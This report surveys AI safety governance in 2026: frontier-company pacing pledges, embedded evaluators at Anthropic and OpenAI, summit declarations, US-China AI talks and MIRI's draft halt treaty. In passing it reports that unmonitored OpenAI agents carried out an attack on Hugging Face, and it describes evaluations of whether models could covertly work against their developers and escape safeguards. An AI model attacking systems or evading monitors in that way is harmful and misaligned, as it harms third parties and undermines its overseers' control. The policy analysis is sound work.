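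1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

In September, Anthropic committed only to the first step, accepting scrutiny without waiting for its rivals, and called on governments to require the same of other frontier companies. It did not promise to slow down if its rivals did not. Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination in the second step were legally difficult and would need government support.

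Amodei followed this up on 30 November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which outlined legislation based on risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of the frontier more generally. This time Anthropic also took steps that could cost it business. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. Lotz (2026) also reported a delay in training in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

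These actions went beyond what Anthropic had promised in its policy, but the company can reverse them. Amodei called them first steps that Anthropic hoped to formalise over time, and he still considered a general halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable. Anthropic planned to produce a policy framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, according to a roadmap published on 19 October and reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). Pausing general release also doesn't by itself stop a company from using its new models for AI research, the main source of the acceleration that worries Amodei.

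The idea had support inside several companies before the first essay. By 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 people had signed Pacing the Frontier, a public statement by employees of frontier AI companies. They included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged that independent evaluators would have employee-like access to OpenAI too. In a later policy paper, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI supported pacing through government intervention and collective action among developers, and said it would soon publish concrete proposals.

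### Evaluators inside the companies

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions.

METR had access to internal data for its 5 November report on AI research at Anthropic. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and said that the company's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers speed up. The public therefore can't check much of the evidence for METR's findings.

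On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. Most of the terms below come from Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and the terms for Transluce come from its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Assessor at OpenAI | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six staff for four months, two public reports |
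| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour | METR sets its priorities within agreed limits; a second assessment, of monitoring, is planned |
| Transluce | The scope and quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks on site |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

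Critics said that this was much less than Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that the assessors had narrow assignments, that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. She said conversations with staff matter because "They tell you what you're missing." OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time (NPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). It also said that assessors could ask to speak to employees it had not approved in advance.

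Apollo's terms with OpenAI limit what it can publish. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but can't request redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo called the right to explain its working conditions essential to the arrangement.

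That right soon proved useful. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Apollo said OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. The limits might prevent Apollo from determining whether the models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect it. Rivals deciding whether to trust OpenAI would then learn only that these questions remained unanswered.

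### Whether a strict first mover drew others in

Mowshowitz describes Altman's September pledge as a response to Anthropic's, and this account is the best evidence that one company's commitment prompted another's. But OpenAI had other reasons to act. Its own agents had carried out the Hugging Face attack, and it presented the November agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord, without mentioning Altman's pledge.

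Constantin reports that in August, before Amodei's first essay appeared, OpenAI also paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning intended to prepare models for release and put its largest training run on hold. It also made a new form of monitoring compulsory for training its most capable models, which takes roughly 20% more computing. The model that attacked Hugging Face had not been monitored, because OpenAI had underestimated it. Because OpenAI had already acted, Anthropic's example probably influenced the form of its response more than the decision to respond, and the version OpenAI adopted was weaker.

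Amodei's "Race to the Top" theory of how companies influence each other relies partly on recruitment. He asks new employees who chose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down. He says once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz replies that applicants may praise a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would give rivals a false impression of how important the practice is. He still thinks the effects are usually good.

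His larger objection is that Anthropic competes to build the most powerful AI so that it can lead on safety, which encourages rivals to race as well. He also considers Anthropic's own safety standards far too low, so he doesn't think getting rivals to copy them justifies a faster race. Amodei says that a leading company does more to raise other companies' standards, but admits that being ahead also accelerates the field and that a company in second place still has some influence. They therefore disagree largely about how much extra influence the lead brings and whether it justifies the additional speed. OpenAI's partial imitation can't settle that, because nobody knows whether it would have copied a slightly less successful Anthropic.

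Critics have also questioned what Anthropic wants the law to require of everyone. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in October that a leaked draft bill from the company would have overridden so much state law that it was not clearly better than no bill. Amodei wrote instead in the November essay that a federal law should mainly set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas, a position Mowshowitz strongly agreed with.

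The pause in releases will be a harder test of Anthropic's influence than embedded evaluators were. A company can admit evaluators without slowing its releases, but it would lose sales by matching the pause, and a company that keeps releasing models may win Anthropic's customers.

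## Government declarations on AI safety and who signed them

International summits have produced five main declarations on AI since 2023. None is legally binding or has a procedure for dealing with a government that ignores it. Comparing them can therefore show how wording relates to signatures, but little about compliance.

| Declaration | Signatories | US | China | UK | Most demanding request |
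|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Yes | Developers of the most capable models should test them for safety and be open about how they will handle dangerous abilities |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | Yes | No | Yes | Governments should create or expand AI safety institutes and cooperate on research |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 | No | Yes | No | AI should be safe, secure and trustworthy, with no specific duty attached |
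| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Industry should take voluntary measures to make AI secure |
| Paris, November 2026 | 9 countries and 9 companies | No | No | Yes | Developers should comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, with independent evaluation |

Companies signed the November 2026 declaration alongside heads of government. In the text published by the Dutch government, developers also promise to disclose known risks and to install mechanisms that can shut a model down, even during training. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers, and all signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a common format.

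Several of these promises have loopholes. Developers promise to support independent evaluation only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", and the promise to follow national standards requires little in a country without them. The nine companies include Mistral, which by June 2026 had not published the safety framework it promised in Seoul. Companies apparently did not have to keep the Seoul pledge to sign the later one.

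### Whether weaker wording drew more signatures

The extremes of the table are consistent with a trade-off. Nine governments signed the text with the firmest duties, and more than 80 signed the one that most plainly leaves safety to industry.

The United States is the clearest case. It refused to sign the Paris statement of February 2025, and Vice President J.D. Vance told that summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry. A year later the same administration signed the New Delhi Declaration, which stresses "industry-led voluntary measures", as MeriTalk reported. This text was closer to the American position, which had hardly changed. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in New Delhi for separate rules for each sector and use.

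Britain also refused to sign the Paris statement, but for nearly the opposite reason. Its government said the text offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address hard questions of national security. So a declaration can also lose a signatory by being too vague. Britain has since signed both the loosest and the strictest of the five texts.

The pattern is less clear in the middle of the table, because either Bletchley or Seoul could count as the more demanding. The day after leaders issued the Seoul Declaration, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on thresholds at which a model's risks would become severe. Their statement was more specific than the declaration and had more than twice as many signatories, mainly because more countries attended the second session. China attended that session but did not sign.

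A count of signatures, like a count of treaty ratifications, also ignores how much each country matters. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, cite a UN scientific panel's estimate that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. With those shares as rough weights for all five texts, the signatory countries account for:

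- Bletchley and New Delhi: at least 90%
- Seoul: 75–85%
- Paris, February 2025: 15–25%
- Paris, November 2026: at most 10%

By this measure, New Delhi's additional signatories added almost nothing to what Bletchley had already achieved with more specific language on safety. The February 2025 text was weak and had little support. The last figure understates the reach of the November 2026 declaration, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed it even though their government did not.

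Five documents could not prove a trade-off between strictness and number of signatories, even if the stricter ones always had fewer. Nobody knows how many governments would have signed a stricter version in New Delhi. Other conditions also differed between summits. The hosts chose whom to invite, and India held a far larger summit than Britain had. The United States got a new president between the Seoul and Paris summits, and the subject shifted from catastrophic risks towards jobs, energy and access to technology. Because signing commits a government to so little, a refusal may reflect dislike of a theme rather than unwillingness to do what the text requests.

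A large meeting may also produce weak safety language because its members care more about other things. The organisers of the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in July 2026, received more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. According to Tanner and colleagues, governments were the only group to put help with building AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. Most countries have no frontier developer to restrain, so they reasonably ask for access to AI instead.

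### What the United States and China have agreed

An agreement between the United States and China alone would cover about nine-tenths of that computing power. Their official contact on AI safety has been brief. At the first talks, in Geneva in May 2024, the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials, a mismatch, according to a Brookings analysis. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva channel did not continue after the change of administration in Washington, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

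Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start a new dialogue on AI. China's commerce ministry said the first session took place as part of trade talks that September (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents. The proposal left out American export controls on chips, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026).

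During Xi's state visit to Washington later that week, the two countries agreed to set up such a channel and hold another round of talks in November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) commit them only to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and to create the channel. As of 17 November, the talks had not yet taken place, and neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Until the two governments define which incidents warrant an alert, nobody can show that either has broken its promise.

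Trump has resisted going further. On 2 October, a week after the state visit, The Star published *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). When the two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

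Bessent said on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should be involved in any military decision that uses AI, and that no major operation should start without one. He added that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Earlier that week, his government had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. By 28 November, neither side had explained how the military understanding would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

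### A strict agreement that begins with two states

A far stricter proposal comes from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects that superintelligent AI built with present methods would probably cause a catastrophe. Their draft treaty would halt progress towards such AI, possibly for decades. The United States and China would lead it, and other countries would join later. Members would:

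- ban any training run above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴
- move every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s into monitored facilities
- restrict research that makes general AI more capable or makes cheating harder to detect
- admit inspectors and accept that the American and Chinese intelligence services will also check

The training limit is a tenth of the training compute at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 already exceeded the limit. Small clusters can stay unmonitored because they are slow. Sixteen H100s running at full speed would need about two years to reach the limit.

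Members would deny non-members AI chips and chipmaking equipment, and would offer security and supervised access to AI infrastructure to countries that join. According to MIRI's *Summary*, if a country outside the agreement still tried to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, carry out targeted cyber or military attacks on the facilities. These penalties go far beyond the Montreal Protocol's trade ban. A member that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice, during which the others may make sure it can't build superintelligence afterwards.

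Scher and colleagues reject partial adherence because they think one developer building superintelligence anywhere would endanger everyone. They estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China also stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 members, yet India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea acquired nuclear weapons outside it. Scher and colleagues think their agreement could not withstand even one such failure.

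They also think members can't keep some terms and drop others. Better methods cut the computing needed to reach a given level of ability by about two-thirds each year. If members limited training but let research continue at that pace, a model that needs 10²⁵ operations today would need only 10²⁴ in about two years and would fall below the ban's threshold. Voluntary chip registration would fail because some owners would refuse, and each government would suspect the other of hiding chips.

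The draft gives members more leeway in ordinary disputes. An accused member has five days to respond, and the governing council can answer a confirmed violation with extra monitoring instead of sanctions. But the council would begin with only the United States and China and would act by consensus, so either could block a finding against itself unless they made an exception for disputes.

Scher and colleagues concede that there is no political will for their agreement, and that the agreement would mean giving up the American lead and some benefits of AI. They also accept that a halt of only five years might reduce the risk substantially compared with racing. This second point weakens the case against incomplete agreements. If delay helps, a halt by the United States and China that lasted only until another country caught up would also help somewhat, provided researchers used the time well.

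### The case for starting with modest measures

Supporters of modest steps want cooperation that works even when governments distrust each other. A paper from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy warns that a government could easily mistake a cyber incident involving AI for deliberate escalation. If the OpenAI agents behind the Hugging Face attack had broken into a Chinese power company instead, the Chinese government would have had reason to suspect the US government, and a prompt warning could have helped both.

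Countries are also less tempted to free ride on incident reporting than on a limit on development. A country that sends a warning gives up no capability, so it doesn't fall behind its rivals, and it lowers its own risk of retaliation. It may still hesitate to reveal an embarrassing failure.

*Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) argues that practical cooperation should exist alongside competition. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials say talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's progress and vulnerabilities. That benefit does not depend on China keeping its promises.

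*Before the first AI crisis*, a September essay from the Institute for Security and Technology (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), says in its title that the two capitals "need a habit of talking". Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on regular contact between officials suggested an effort to make stability more durable. The fate of the Geneva channel shows that such contact can still depend on who is president.

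Shared testing requires more of governments, because they have to reveal how they test models and some of what they find. The November 2026 Paris signatories plan a public repository for this information. In July, a Chinese institute launched a separate initiative to pool evaluation methods internationally. If both projects adopted the same tests, each side could better judge claims about the other's models. A stricter agreement would also require the ability to judge such claims.

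Scher and colleagues also support early steps, as long as they lead to the full agreement. MIRI suggests that countries start by jointly promising not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, while each tracks its own chips. They would then set up secure channels between senior officials and give advance notice of major training runs, and later adopt verified limits. The September agreement includes a channel but not the promise about infrastructure.

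The main disagreement is about time. Scher and colleagues argue that delay spreads chips more widely and makes secret facilities more likely, so governments that proceed slowly may be unable to take the last step. An incident channel does not help locate those chips. Advance notice of training runs would be better preparation, because each government could compare the other's notices with what its own intelligence services observed.
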